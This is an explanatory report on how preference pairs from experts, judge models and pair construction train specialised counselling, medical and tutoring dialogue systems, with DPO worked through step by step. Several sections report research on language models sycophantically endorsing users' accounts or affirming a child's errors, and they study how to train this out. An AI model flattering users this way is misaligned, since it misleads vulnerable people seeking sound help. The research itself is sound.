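# Expert and model-generated preference labels for training specialised dialogue systems

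## What a preference pair is and how it trains a dialogue model

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same point in a conversation, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. After a language model's first training on general text, developers use large sets of these pairs to make it more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones and less likely to produce responses like the rejected ones. This is useful for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tact. For a general assistant, the label usually records which response somebody liked better. Builders of dialogue systems for counselling, medicine or tutoring use the same technique but need a narrower label that records which response is good practice in the field. This is because a pleasant response can be poor counselling, and a pupil may like being given the solution but learn nothing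 from it.

### Two replies to one client

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that helps clients find their own reasons to change, without arguing with them. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration teaches it to addiction counsellors partly through scripted conversations. In one from its *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a client named Jerry comes in because his wife thinks he drinks too much. He admits to trouble with his memory but doesn't think he is "an alcoholic or anything". One possible reply proposes a comprehensive assessment to find out whether he is. The other tells him that he doesn't think things are that bad but does wonder whether he is overdoing it and hurting himself and his marriage.

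The manual favours the second reply. An untrained reader could easily choose the assessment, because it sounds thorough and the other reply contains only information that Jerry supplied. In the manual's script, Jerry responds to the offer of an assessment by objecting that this is not what he came for, and he doubts that counselling will help. After the reflection, he agrees and soon says that he needs to work out what to do about his drinking. His objection to the assessment is an example of sustain talk, which is anything a client says in favour of not changing. A counsellor who argues with sustain talk pushes the client into defending it, and SAMHSA cites several studies that link more sustain talk in sessions to worse treatment outcomes. The manual calls the counsellor's urge to step in and correct the "righting reflex".

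Jerry is a teaching example, so his change of heart isn't evidence, but transcripts of professional sessions support the same conclusion. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) compared these transcripts with conversations held by dialogue systems. It found that the professionals' clients tended to start talking about change through their own reflection, whereas two of the systems began by giving advice.

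Other pairs are harder to label. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) gives two replies to a client who says that the evening's five or six beers are spread out. The first warns that this can still be binge drinking and asks how the client feels about that. The second calls the client's remark a good point and agrees that the manner of drinking matters more than the total. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor can fail by confronting the client or by capitulating and letting the subject of change drop. The first reply leans towards confrontation and the second towards capitulation. Whoever labels the pair has to decide which lapse is worse at this point in the conversation, and counselling training does not always settle the question. When three coders with two years of such training scored single replies for the study, they agreed only a little better than chance on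 how well a reply kept the client's goal in view.

Untrained labellers often miss when a response endorses a user's account of events. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected about 9,000 responses from GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. The model endorsed the poster's account of who was to blame and why more often when told to answer as a close friend than when told to answer as a therapist. As a therapist, it more often offered another way to see the situation. Lay raters, taken by majority vote, caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and they rated the two styles as similarly helpful. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker read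 it as validating or understanding. The 60% figure is stronger evidence because it reflects a majority vote rather than a single crowdworker's reading. But it only measures what raters noticed in a single response. Endorsement is sometimes warranted, and Chi and colleagues did not follow anyone to see whether it did harm.

### From labels to a reward

Training needs these choices in numerical form, and the usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a hidden strength and treats every observed choice as a noisy reflection of those strengths. For dialogue, let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y_1$ and $y_2$ two possible responses, and $r(x,y)$ the hidden strength of response $y$ in that conversation, which the literature calls its reward. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ is then

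$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, only the difference matters: adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. A label therefore carries no information about whether the chosen response is any good. Two poor replies to Jerry produce a chosen and a rejected response just as surely as an excellent reply and a poor one.

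A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to estimate $r$. Developers typically take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number per response. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one ("winner" and "loser"), and $r_\phi$ for the reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

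averaged over all pairs. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score pulls ahead. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dialogue model then generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started.

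Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result. For any reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best possible model $\pi^*$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, gives to response $y$. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can afford to do. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model. Let $g^*(x,y)$, the gain of a response, be the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the best model and its probability under the reference model. Then

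$$r(x,y) = \beta\,g^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same conversation, so the awkward $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice and cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ turns $g^*$ into $g_\theta$ and gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

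Training again minimises the average over all pairs. Here $\theta$ stands for the dialogue model's adjustable parameters, and the logarithms are natural. Each gain $g_\theta$ measures how much a response's probability has changed since training began, and is positive if the probability has risen and negative if it has fallen. The quantity inside the large brackets is the margin.

DPO needs less memory than classic RLHF because it loads two models instead of four. However, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), DPO fits the given preference pairs closely and is highly sensitive to noisy ones, whereas a separate reward model can smooth out some of the noise in its training labels.

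### One update, worked through

In Jerry's pair, the reflection is the chosen reply and the assessment is the rejected one. This example uses $\beta = 0.1$. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both gains and the margin equal 0. The loss is therefore $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5$, about 0.69.

Suppose that after some training the reflection has gained 2 nats against the reference model and the assessment has lost 3. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, so the reflection is now about 7 times as probable as it was and the assessment about 20 times less probable. The margin is

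$$0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47. The next update on this pair again pushes the reflection up and the assessment down, though more gently than at first. Its strength depends on a weight, $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

If the label is reversed and everything else stays the same, the margin becomes −0.5 and the loss about 0.97. The update now makes the assessment more probable and the reflection less so. Its weight is 0.62, about 1.6 times what it would have been with the right label. DPO deliberately gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But a mislabelled pair that the model has learned to order correctly gets the same extra weight as a genuine mistake.

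The constant $\beta$ affects how far the model must shift before the loss on a pair becomes small. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value Chen and colleagues used for their main experiments, the same two shifts give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08. Shifting further would reduce the loss very little, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference.

The loss also depends only on the gap. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, with a larger drop for the rejected one, and that some of the lost probability may go to responses that are not in the data. A correct label on Jerry's pair therefore teaches the model to rank the reflection above the assessment, but does not guarantee that the model will produce the reflection.

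### Who or what supplies the label

Swapping the label reversed the update, and neither loss contains a term for where the label came from. In the early work, people supplied the labels. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by having humans choose between clips of play, and by 2019 researchers were applying the idea to language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established the standard sequence of example answers, reward model and reinforcement learning, and ChatGPT made it famous. Also in 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a language model as the labeller. The model read two responses and a written principle, and picked the response that fitted the principle better. DPO followed in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that it produced no influential models until that autumn, when developers found that it needed unusually low learning rates. Most of the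 popular public datasets for DPO-style training now contain labels from a strong model, while companies still treat human preference data as a commercial advantage.

The preference label for a specialised dialogue system can come from four sources. An expert label comes from a person trained in the field, such as a therapist, physician or teacher, who compares or scores the responses. A judge model is a separate language model that compares or scores them, usually using a rubric (a written list of criteria). In self-judgement, the model being trained scores its own responses, as in self-rewarding training. A label by construction follows from how the developers made the pair, without anyone comparing the responses. For example, the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 learned from pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen response and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one.

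Published terms do not always distinguish these sources. "AI feedback" covers both judge models and self-judgement, although a model that judges its own work raises problems that an outside judge may not. Some papers call a stronger teacher model an "expert", so "expert preference data" may involve no therapist or physician. In this report, an expert is always a person. A judge model supplies the labels that a reward model learns from. Datasets often combine label sources. For example, Chen and colleagues had one model write deliberately bad counselling replies, which is labelling by construction, and then had a judge model from another family score the candidates before they formed the pairs.

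### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent labelling gives the same label. Validity is the degree to which a label measures what it is meant to measure, here good practice in the field. The rule "always choose the longer reply" is perfectly reliable, since anyone who applies it gets the same labels every time. It also gives the right label in Jerry's case, where the manual's reflection has 25 words and the offer of an assessment has 22. But for a client with no interest in giving up drinking completely, SAMHSA suggests two short sentences telling the client that the decision is theirs alone. The rule would wrongly prefer a long paragraph on liver disease. This kind of error can happen in practice, because frontier models used as judges are known to favour longer replies.

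Poor reliability can also be a sign of poor validity. In the motivational interviewing study, one of the three coders gave high persistence scores to replies that pushed an agenda, the confusion the persistence scale was meant to prevent. That coder and the others were partly measuring different things. Averaging their scores would give a more stable result, but it would still be unclear what that result measured.

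*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the ordinary use of human labels rests on three assumptions, each of which holds to varying degrees: that each annotator has a preference about the response, that the labelling task validly captures it, and that combining annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. Specialised dialogue needs a further assumption, that the captured preference matches good practice. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic ones "low-noise and high-bias", meaning that people are less reliable and models less valid. For lay labellers in emotional support, "low-bias" looks doubtful. The raters in Chi and colleagues' study missed four in ten of the confirmed endorsements even after a majority vote, and if they share a blind spot, recruiting more of them would make the votes more consistent without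 removing the blind spot.

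## Where the two candidate responses come from

Trained labellers may not share the blind spots of lay raters, but they too can only rank the two responses they are given. If both replies to Jerry argue with him, the model gets no example of a reflection, whichever reply the labeller prefers. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) splits preference data into three distributions, which supply the conversations, the responses and the labels, and a labeller controls only the last of these.

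In the motivational interviewing study, Chen and colleagues varied the fault in the rejected replies, and the trained models behaved differently as a result. The chosen replies scored high on both persistence, meaning they kept the client's goal in view, and attunement to the client. When the rejected replies capitulated, the trained model was hard to distinguish from the untrained one, winning 52% of comparisons on persistence and 53% on attunement. When the rejected replies confronted the client, the trained model won 61% on attunement but only 40% on persistence. Training against confrontational replies made the model gentler but also less persistent, even though every chosen reply kept the client's goal in view.

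### Two samples from the model being trained

The most direct way to get two candidate responses is to sample both from the model being trained. Such responses are called on-policy, and those from any other source, human or machine, are called off-policy. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of general language models, describes a typical method. For each prompt, the developers sampled four responses from the model, scored them with a judge model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They then dropped pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the other.

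One model wrote both responses, so authorship cannot predict the label. If the judge favours longer answers, length could still predict it, because the cut-off would allow a 140-token reply to be paired with a 100-token one, and the longer reply could win every time.

The larger limit is the range of techniques the model already uses. Suppose a model answers clients like Jerry with a reflection once in 20 attempts. Four samples then contain at least one reflection only 19% of the time ($1 - 0.95^4$). In the other 81% of cases, no labeller can mark a reflection as chosen. If the model reflects once in 100 attempts, the 19% drops to 4%. Responses that show a technique the model hardly ever uses therefore have to come from another source.

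### Responses from different models

Developers who want more variety take candidates from several models; the counselling dataset PsyCoPref draws on 20. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) studies how such mixing affects training. It sorts preference datasets into three common types, based on where the responses come from and how they are labelled. In the first, both responses come from the same source and a reward model picks the better one. In the second, the responses come from different sources and a reward model again picks the better one. In the third, the sources also differ, but the response from the stronger model is always labelled as the better one.

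Huang and Goyal built all three from the same 60,000 general prompts and used them to train LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with DPO. The outside responses came from Mistral-7B and the stronger Gemma-2-9B. The table shows how often a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of older GPT-4 models on two chat benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Label | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
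|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.6% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Two LLaMA-2 responses | Reward model | 22.4% | 16.8% | 16.7% |
| Two Gemma responses | Reward model | 15.9% | 13.1% | 11.6% |
| Two Mistral responses | Reward model | 15.5% | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| One Gemma, one Mistral | Reward model | 14.1% | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| One Gemma, one Mistral | Gemma always chosen | 13.3% | 9.0% | 6.7% |

The last two rows contain the same responses. In about 30% of the pairs, the reward model scored Mistral's answer higher, but the fixed rule labelled Gemma's as preferred. This difference in labels was enough to turn an improvement on all three measures into a decline on two. The trained model also picked up Gemma's style. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most after training, five were emoji and most of the others were formatting marks, such as the asterisks that produce bold type.

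Pairing responses from different models may do less harm than the table suggests. The same-source pairs were the best and worst of five samples, whereas the mixed pairs used a single response from each model. When Huang and Goyal chose the mixed pair with the widest reward margin from five responses per model, the length-adjusted win rate rose to 16.2%, slightly above the results for two Gemma or two Mistral responses. Pairs of LLaMA-2's own responses still did far better, but for the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, pairs of Gemma responses did about as well as the model's own.

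To explain these results, Huang and Goyal propose a score for each pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator represents the difference that training should teach, and the denominator represents all the differences between the responses. A pair therefore scores highly when its responses differ in little except quality. LLaMA-2's own pairs averaged about ten times the DCRM of the fixed-label pairs. Across datasets, the average score correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, but at only 0.20 with the gain on MT-Bench, a multi-turn test, which makes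 it the closest of the three to a counselling session. When Huang and Goyal selected LLaMA-2 pairs only for similarity, the length-adjusted win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% when they used the full score.

In specialised dialogue, the weak point of DCRM is its numerator, the reward margin. Huang and Goyal class empathy, tone and caring as irrelevant features, which is reasonable for factual questions, but in counselling these are a large part of what the label should capture. A general reward model may score a reflection and a lecture about the same. The pair would then get a DCRM near zero, even though it contains exactly the difference the system should learn.

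### Practitioners' own turns

Records of real consultations supply human-written candidates. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which describes privacy-preserving training for medical dialogue, always uses the physician's original reply as the chosen response. The rejected response comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which plays a non-expert assistant and gives plausible but less specific replies. The developers discard pairs whose replies mean nearly the same thing. An optional filter also keeps only pairs in which the physician's reply scores clearly higher on a formula based on length, refusals and the density of medical terms. This method yields tens of thousands of pairs without any annotation. But the filter favours physicians who use many medical terms, so a reward model could do well on these pairs largely by counting those terms.

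*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) reverses *PrivMedChat*'s labelling of doctors' turns. It uses the doctor's original reply as the rejected response and a more soothing rewrite of it as the chosen one. The two projects don't necessarily disagree about medicine. *PrivMedChat* aims to make the model more specific than a layperson, while the other project takes the doctor's knowledge as given and aims to add comfort. Knowing that a doctor wrote a reply therefore doesn't settle which of its qualities the label should reward, and merging the datasets would train a model both towards and away from the way doctors write.

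Pairing a person's text with a model's can also make the trained model worse even when the person's answer is reliably correct. In a pilot on school mathematics, Huang and Goyal used human-written solutions as the chosen responses and LLaMA-2's attempts as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The human solutions contained more digits, so the trained model produced more digits, in repetitive and meaningless calculations. A counselling model could likewise learn to sound like a session transcript without learning when to reflect.

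### Replies spoiled on purpose

Authorship is a weaker clue to which response is preferred if both responses start as the same text. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for conversation practice with autistic children. Its standard for a good response is applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a therapy that teaches skills in small steps and rewards correct responses. If a child says that apples are blue, an ABA therapist should repeat or simplify the question and give some help, without agreeing or offering praise. If the child asks for sweets instead of answering, the therapist should stay with the question. The training targets sycophancy, in which the model affirms the child's error or follows the child off the subject.

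GPT-4.1 started from 500 real dialogue histories and replaced the child's last answer with an error or an evasion. A fine-tuned model playing the doctor then replied, and GPT-4.1 checked the reply for sycophancy. A good reply became the chosen response, and GPT-4.1 spoiled a copy with as few edits as possible to make the rejected one. A sycophantic reply became the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 repaired a copy to make the chosen one. The labels therefore depend on GPT-4.1's check as well as on how the pairs were built. Finally, a specialist with four years' experience in autism intervention removed the pairs that did not meet ABA requirements, leaving 912 of 1,000.

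Because GPT-4.1 edited responses in both directions, authorship was probably a weak predictor of the label. The doctor model passed GPT-4.1's check on 58% of the test conversations. If the training conversations were similar, GPT-4.1's edited version was the chosen response in about four pairs out of ten and the rejected one in the rest. Length was a better predictor, with chosen replies averaging 16 Chinese characters and rejected ones 13. When the researchers removed the instruction to edit minimally, the averages rose to 23 and 15.

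Before preference training, the Qwen-based model avoided sycophancy in 58% of 182 test replies, by GPT-4.1's count. Fine-tuning it to imitate only the chosen replies raised this to 68%, and ordinary DPO on the pairs raised it to 87%, so the rejected replies accounted for much of the improvement. A human expert's counts for the starting model and the DPO model were within about one percentage point of GPT-4.1's. The minimal edits had a smaller effect. DPO reached 84% without them, a difference of five replies, although all eight training methods that Lai and colleagues tried did somewhat worse without the edits.

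DPO also damaged the model's language. Its replies to the test conversations nearly doubled in average length, from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and became more repetitive. After a child said that excavators have wings, the model corrected the error but then asked what type of machine it was again and again. Lai and colleagues trace this to the text that the two responses share, which DPO disturbs although it has nothing to do with the label. Their own method, TD-DPO, gives each token of the rejected response a weight $w_t$, so that its gain becomes

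$$g_\theta(x,y_l) = \sum_t w_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Tokens in the edited parts get a weight of 2 and shared tokens 0.5. With this change, 92% of replies avoided sycophancy and the average length fell to 7.8 tokens.

The test conversations came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, so these percentages measure only the two faults that the pairs were meant to correct. For a broader check, three clinicians rated 50 conversations in which GPT-4o played the child. The TD-DPO model scored highest overall among the models and came closest to real doctors on adherence to ABA, with 3.27 out of 4.

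Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, used much cruder contrasts. They collected 4,455 posts by people seeking support in Reddit's mental health communities. For each post, GPT-4.1 summarised other users' comments into a single chosen reply and was told to add no advice of its own. It then wrote the rejected reply using one of 11 negative support strategies, such as minimising the person's distress, moralising or turning the conversation to oneself, and had to include at least three unhelpful suggestions. This combination of a single source and a fixed label falls outside Huang and Goyal's three types. One advantage is that neither authorship nor length should reveal much about which reply was labelled as chosen, because GPT-4.1 wrote both at a target length of roughly 250 words.

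The researchers first fine-tuned three small models to imitate the chosen replies and then ran DPO on the pairs. Their main measure was the share of a model's suggestions that matched the advice in the chosen replies to similar posts. Imitation raised this share from 0.30 to 0.47 for Qwen 3-4B and from 0.32 to 0.50 for Gemma-4-E4B. After DPO, Qwen scored 0.48 and Gemma 0.50. MediPhi, a medical model, began at 0.46 and scored 0.48 after imitation and 0.47 after DPO. On a measure of how well the replies matched the reference replies in topic, all three models ended with lower scores than before fine-tuning, and Gemma's score fell 32.5% on posts about trauma and abuse.

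A likely reason for DPO's small effect is that a model just trained to imitate kind replies would rarely tell a grieving person that others have it worse, and training a model against responses it would not produce can leave its behaviour unchanged. Lai and colleagues instead used rejected replies that were either the doctor model's own mistakes or lightly edited copies of its good replies. Chandra and colleagues could also have missed a benefit, because they counted matching advice and did not test whether DPO made the models less likely to minimise or moralise.

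### Whose authority the label rests on

When nobody compares the two responses, the label relies on an earlier judgement. For the autism pairs, GPT-4.1 applied the ABA rulebook and one specialist checked the result. For the Reddit pairs, other users voted, and a comment qualified as the chosen reply if it had at least one more upvote than downvotes. Chandra and colleagues warn that online communities can spread stigma and harmful advice. They tried to build the rejected replies from downvoted comments, but gave up because the votes often reflected engagement rather than relevance. This is a reason to doubt the chosen replies too, since their upvotes came from the same communities.

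Pairs that use a counsellor's original turn rely on the authority of the profession. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 6,948 such pairs to test reward models, not to train a dialogue system. They used 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps clients to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The counsellor's turn is always the chosen response. A language model wrote the rejected one, with a subtle fault based on one of 21 negative experiences that therapy clients have reported, such as being judged or not being listened to. Some cases come from textbooks and the American Psychological Association. Others come from *DiaCBT* (2025), a synthetic dataset, so some of the chosen responses did not come from real counsellors.

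Reward models could also use authorship to tell chosen replies from rejected ones, because ten language models wrote all the rejected replies and none of the chosen ones. Zhou and colleagues removed replies of extreme length, but they did not compare good replies from these models with poor ones from counsellors. The top-ranked reward model preferred the counsellor's turn to a single faulty reply in 86% of pairs, and to all four faulty replies in 67% of the harder tests. Some of that success could come from recognising how counsellors write. To support the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues also had reward models select the best of 16 new replies and measured how closely the selected replies resembled a reference counsellor's wording. The benchmark's ranking of reward models correlated at 0.70 with the ranking on this task, but a reward model that merely recognised counsellors' phrasing would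 do well on both.

The labels themselves were more reliable. Three licensed CBT practitioners each chose the better reply in 200 of the pairs. Individually, they picked the counsellor's turn in 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs. All three agreed in 84% of pairs, and the majority chose the counsellor's turn in 96%. These figures imply that all three preferred the counsellor's turn in 80% of pairs, two of the three preferred it in 16%, and all three preferred the supposedly harmful reply in the remaining 4%, or about eight pairs.

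Four per cent is a low error rate for labels that nobody assigned by hand. By comparison, Lai and colleagues' specialist discarded about 9% of the autism pairs, and the rule that Gemma always beats Mistral contradicted the reward model about 30% of the time. But the eight pairs are clear errors, because all three licensed therapists rejected the reply labelled as better. In a benchmark, such pairs would penalise a reward model for agreeing with the therapists, and training on them would push the dialogue model towards the rejected replies.

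## How trained experts label the pairs

The three practitioners in Zhou and colleagues' study checked labels that the dataset's design had already fixed. In expert labelling, by contrast, the practitioner's judgement becomes the label. What the label measures depends partly on the practitioner's skill and partly on whom the developers recruit, what they show the recruits, which answers they allow and how they turn those answers into pairs.

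### Recruitment, display and instructions

Projects define an expert in different ways. For Google's *LearnLM* (2024), a version of the Gemini model adapted for tutoring, evaluators needed an advanced degree and at least two years' experience as a tutor. Those who played pupils also had to pass a quiz on the procedure. For *ChatThero*, a dialogue system for addiction recovery, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) wrote their labelling protocol for licensed therapists. Other people evaluated the finished system, and the main text describes them as two licensed physicians, while the appendix describes them as volunteers with at least five years' experience in neurology, psychology or a related specialty.

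Degrees and licences are easy to check, but neither proves skill in a particular method. An experienced neurologist may never have practised motivational interviewing, and might well prefer a reply that gives an assessment to one that reflects back what the client said. Developers could test for the skill directly by asking recruits to label a few pairs from a training manual that states which reply is better and why.

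Careful comparisons are also blind, so labellers do not know who or what wrote each response. The educators who played pupils for *LearnLM* talked to two unlabelled tutors in random order. With random ordering, a labeller's habit of preferring the first response adds noise to the labels but does not consistently favour one system.

The instructions then define which response counts as better. When Google collected preference labels to train LearnLM, it began each conversation with a different teaching instruction and asked raters how well the model's responses followed it. A typical instruction is not to reveal the answer. Google chose this criterion because ideal tutoring varies too much between subjects, ages and cultures for a single definition. The labels therefore measure how well a response follows an instruction, and their validity depends on how sound that instruction is. Google does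 not say whether these raters were teachers. Its degree and experience requirements applied to the people who evaluated the finished model.

Written rationales help developers find out which standard a labeller applied. Google's team analysed 203 explanations from the educators who had played pupils. Among those who preferred LearnLM, 34% mentioned whether a tutor gave away answers, compared with 19% of those who preferred another model. The second group mentioned clarity and conversation style slightly more often. A preference label doesn't record which of these reasons the educator had, and only the concern about giving away answers is clearly about teaching technique.

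Some experts' rationales are more informative than others. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators compared tutors without knowing which model was which. One English specialist praised a tutor for splitting the task into small steps instead of supplying the answer. A mathematics specialist called one tutor "a million per cent better", which gives a developer nothing to check.

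### One judgement and its training pairs

ChatThero's appendix describes a protocol for turning therapists' judgements into training data. A therapist reads the conversation so far and two AI-generated responses, A and B, then compares the responses on empathy, choice of therapeutic strategy and clarity. The therapist records a judgement and a rationale. Each possible judgement affects the training data differently.

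| Therapist's judgement | Chosen response | Rejected response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is clearly better | A | B | 1 |
| B is clearly better | B | A | 1 |
| No preference | None | None | 0 |
| Neither is acceptable | Therapist's new reply | A in one pair, B in the other | 2 |

In an invented example, a client six weeks off opioids says he will see his old friends at a wedding on Saturday, and that one night won't undo anything. Response A tells him he is about to throw everything away and must stay home. Response B tells him he has earned a night off and knows his own limits. The therapist labelling the pair rejects both. Response A will probably make the client defend his plan. Response B is dangerous because his tolerance has fallen and his old dose could now kill him. The therapist writes a third reply: "You want to be there on Saturday, and you've also worked hard for these six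 weeks. Could we talk about what your body can and can't handle now, and what would help you get through the evening?"

The training file gains two pairs, with the therapist's reply chosen over A in one and over B in the other. Neither pair records that B was worse than A, although the therapist knew that B could be fatal.

If response A had been a good reflection, the therapist would have marked it as preferred, giving a single pair. If both responses had been good reflections in different words, the therapist would have recorded no preference, and the developers would have discarded the comparison.

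The protocol is ambiguous about bad replies. Therapists are supposed to record no preference when both responses are "equally poor", but write a new reply when neither is acceptable. Both conditions can easily apply at once. The sample output format adds to the confusion because it has codes for A, B and neither, but none for no preference. So one therapist could record no preference and produce no pairs, while another with the same opinion of the replies could write a new one and produce two.

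Discarding ties keeps weak preferences out of the data. Zhou and colleagues did not let their practitioners declare a tie, so a nearly arbitrary choice counted as much as a firm preference. This would matter in DPO training, because the loss has no term for the labeller's confidence. How many comparisons a tie rule removes depends on how different the responses are. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians made blinded comparisons between a medical model and the version it was trained from. They declared a tie on overall impression in only 2% of 97 cases and preferred the trained model in 88%, so the difference was usually obvious. Comparing two samples from the same model would probably produce more ties.

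The rewriting rule lets labellers do more than rank the replies they are given. But it weakens the comparison, because the therapist who writes the new reply automatically declares it the winner, and nobody compares it blind with A and B. A second therapist could do so, and could catch a rewrite that is worse than the therapist who wrote it thinks.

### Who labelled ChatThero's pairs

The appendix presents the therapist protocol as the way to construct "high-quality DPO preference pairs". But according to the main text, GPT-4o ranked the candidate replies used for single-session training, with GPT-4o-mini playing a resistant patient. GPT-4o ranked the replies for empathy, clinical relevance, safety and concreteness. The ranking prompt, also in the appendix, is written for "either GPT-4o or a licensed clinical professional" and lists five criteria, which don't include safety or concreteness.

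The account of multi-session training is similarly unclear. The main text adds criteria, such as whether a reply uses earlier visits correctly, and cites a table in the appendix, but the therapist protocol in that table does not mention these criteria. Wang and colleagues do not report how many pairs therapists labelled. GPT-4o seems to have labelled the single-session pairs, while the therapists' share of the rest is unknown and could be zero.

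Who labelled the training pairs affects how to interpret ChatThero's results. Before DPO, simulated patients reached a motivation score of 4 out of 5 after 48% of the allowed turns. After DPO, they reached it after 26%. GPT-4o assigned these scores. If it had also labelled the training pairs, part of the gain could come from the model learning to produce replies that GPT-4o scores highly. If therapists had labelled them, the gain would be better evidence of improved counselling, because the labeller and the scorer would be independent. Wang and colleagues also asked blinded clinicians to compare the models, so their case does not rest on GPT-4o alone, but having clinicians evaluate the finished system does not make the training labels expert labels. Readers need to know who labelled the training pairs, and how many, before they credit a result to clinical expertise.

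### Teachers who label while grading

Labelling usually means extra work for experts. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, avoided much of this extra work by collecting labels from teaching assistants who were already grading homework in a university probability course. For each student's answer, the teaching assistant saw two suggested comments, one from GPT-4o and one from a small Llama model that the researchers were training. The teaching assistant could use either comment, edit one or write a new one.

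A suggestion used unchanged produced one pair, with the other suggestion as the rejected response. An edited or new comment produced two pairs, because it counted as better than both suggestions. After each assignment, the researchers ran DPO on the new pairs, which averaged 1,408, and used the updated model for the next assignment. The course ran twice during the study, with about 300 students each time.

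Excluding one assignment with technical problems, the assistants wrote their own comments for between 49% and 71% of answers. Each of these comments produces two pairs, so an assistant's writing would be the chosen response in roughly 66% to 83% of the pairs. Most of the training signal therefore came from the assistants' writing rather than from their choices between two suggestions. Their comments gave the model examples that neither system had generated. They also made authorship a strong clue to the label, because a model had written every rejected comment.

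A pair made up of a suggestion and a lightly edited version of it is less prone to this problem. It resembles the minimally edited pairs for autism training, except that a teacher has decided what needed to change.

To test the trained model, ten current and former members of the course staff compared comments on student answers it had not seen, without knowing which system had written each comment. They preferred the DPO model's comments in 56.8% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, and found both unsuitable in the other 3%. On a five-point scale for insight, the DPO model scored 3.13 and GPT-4o 2.79. An earlier version of the Llama model, trained only to imitate past feedback, scored 2.82, so imitation alone did not account for the improvement.

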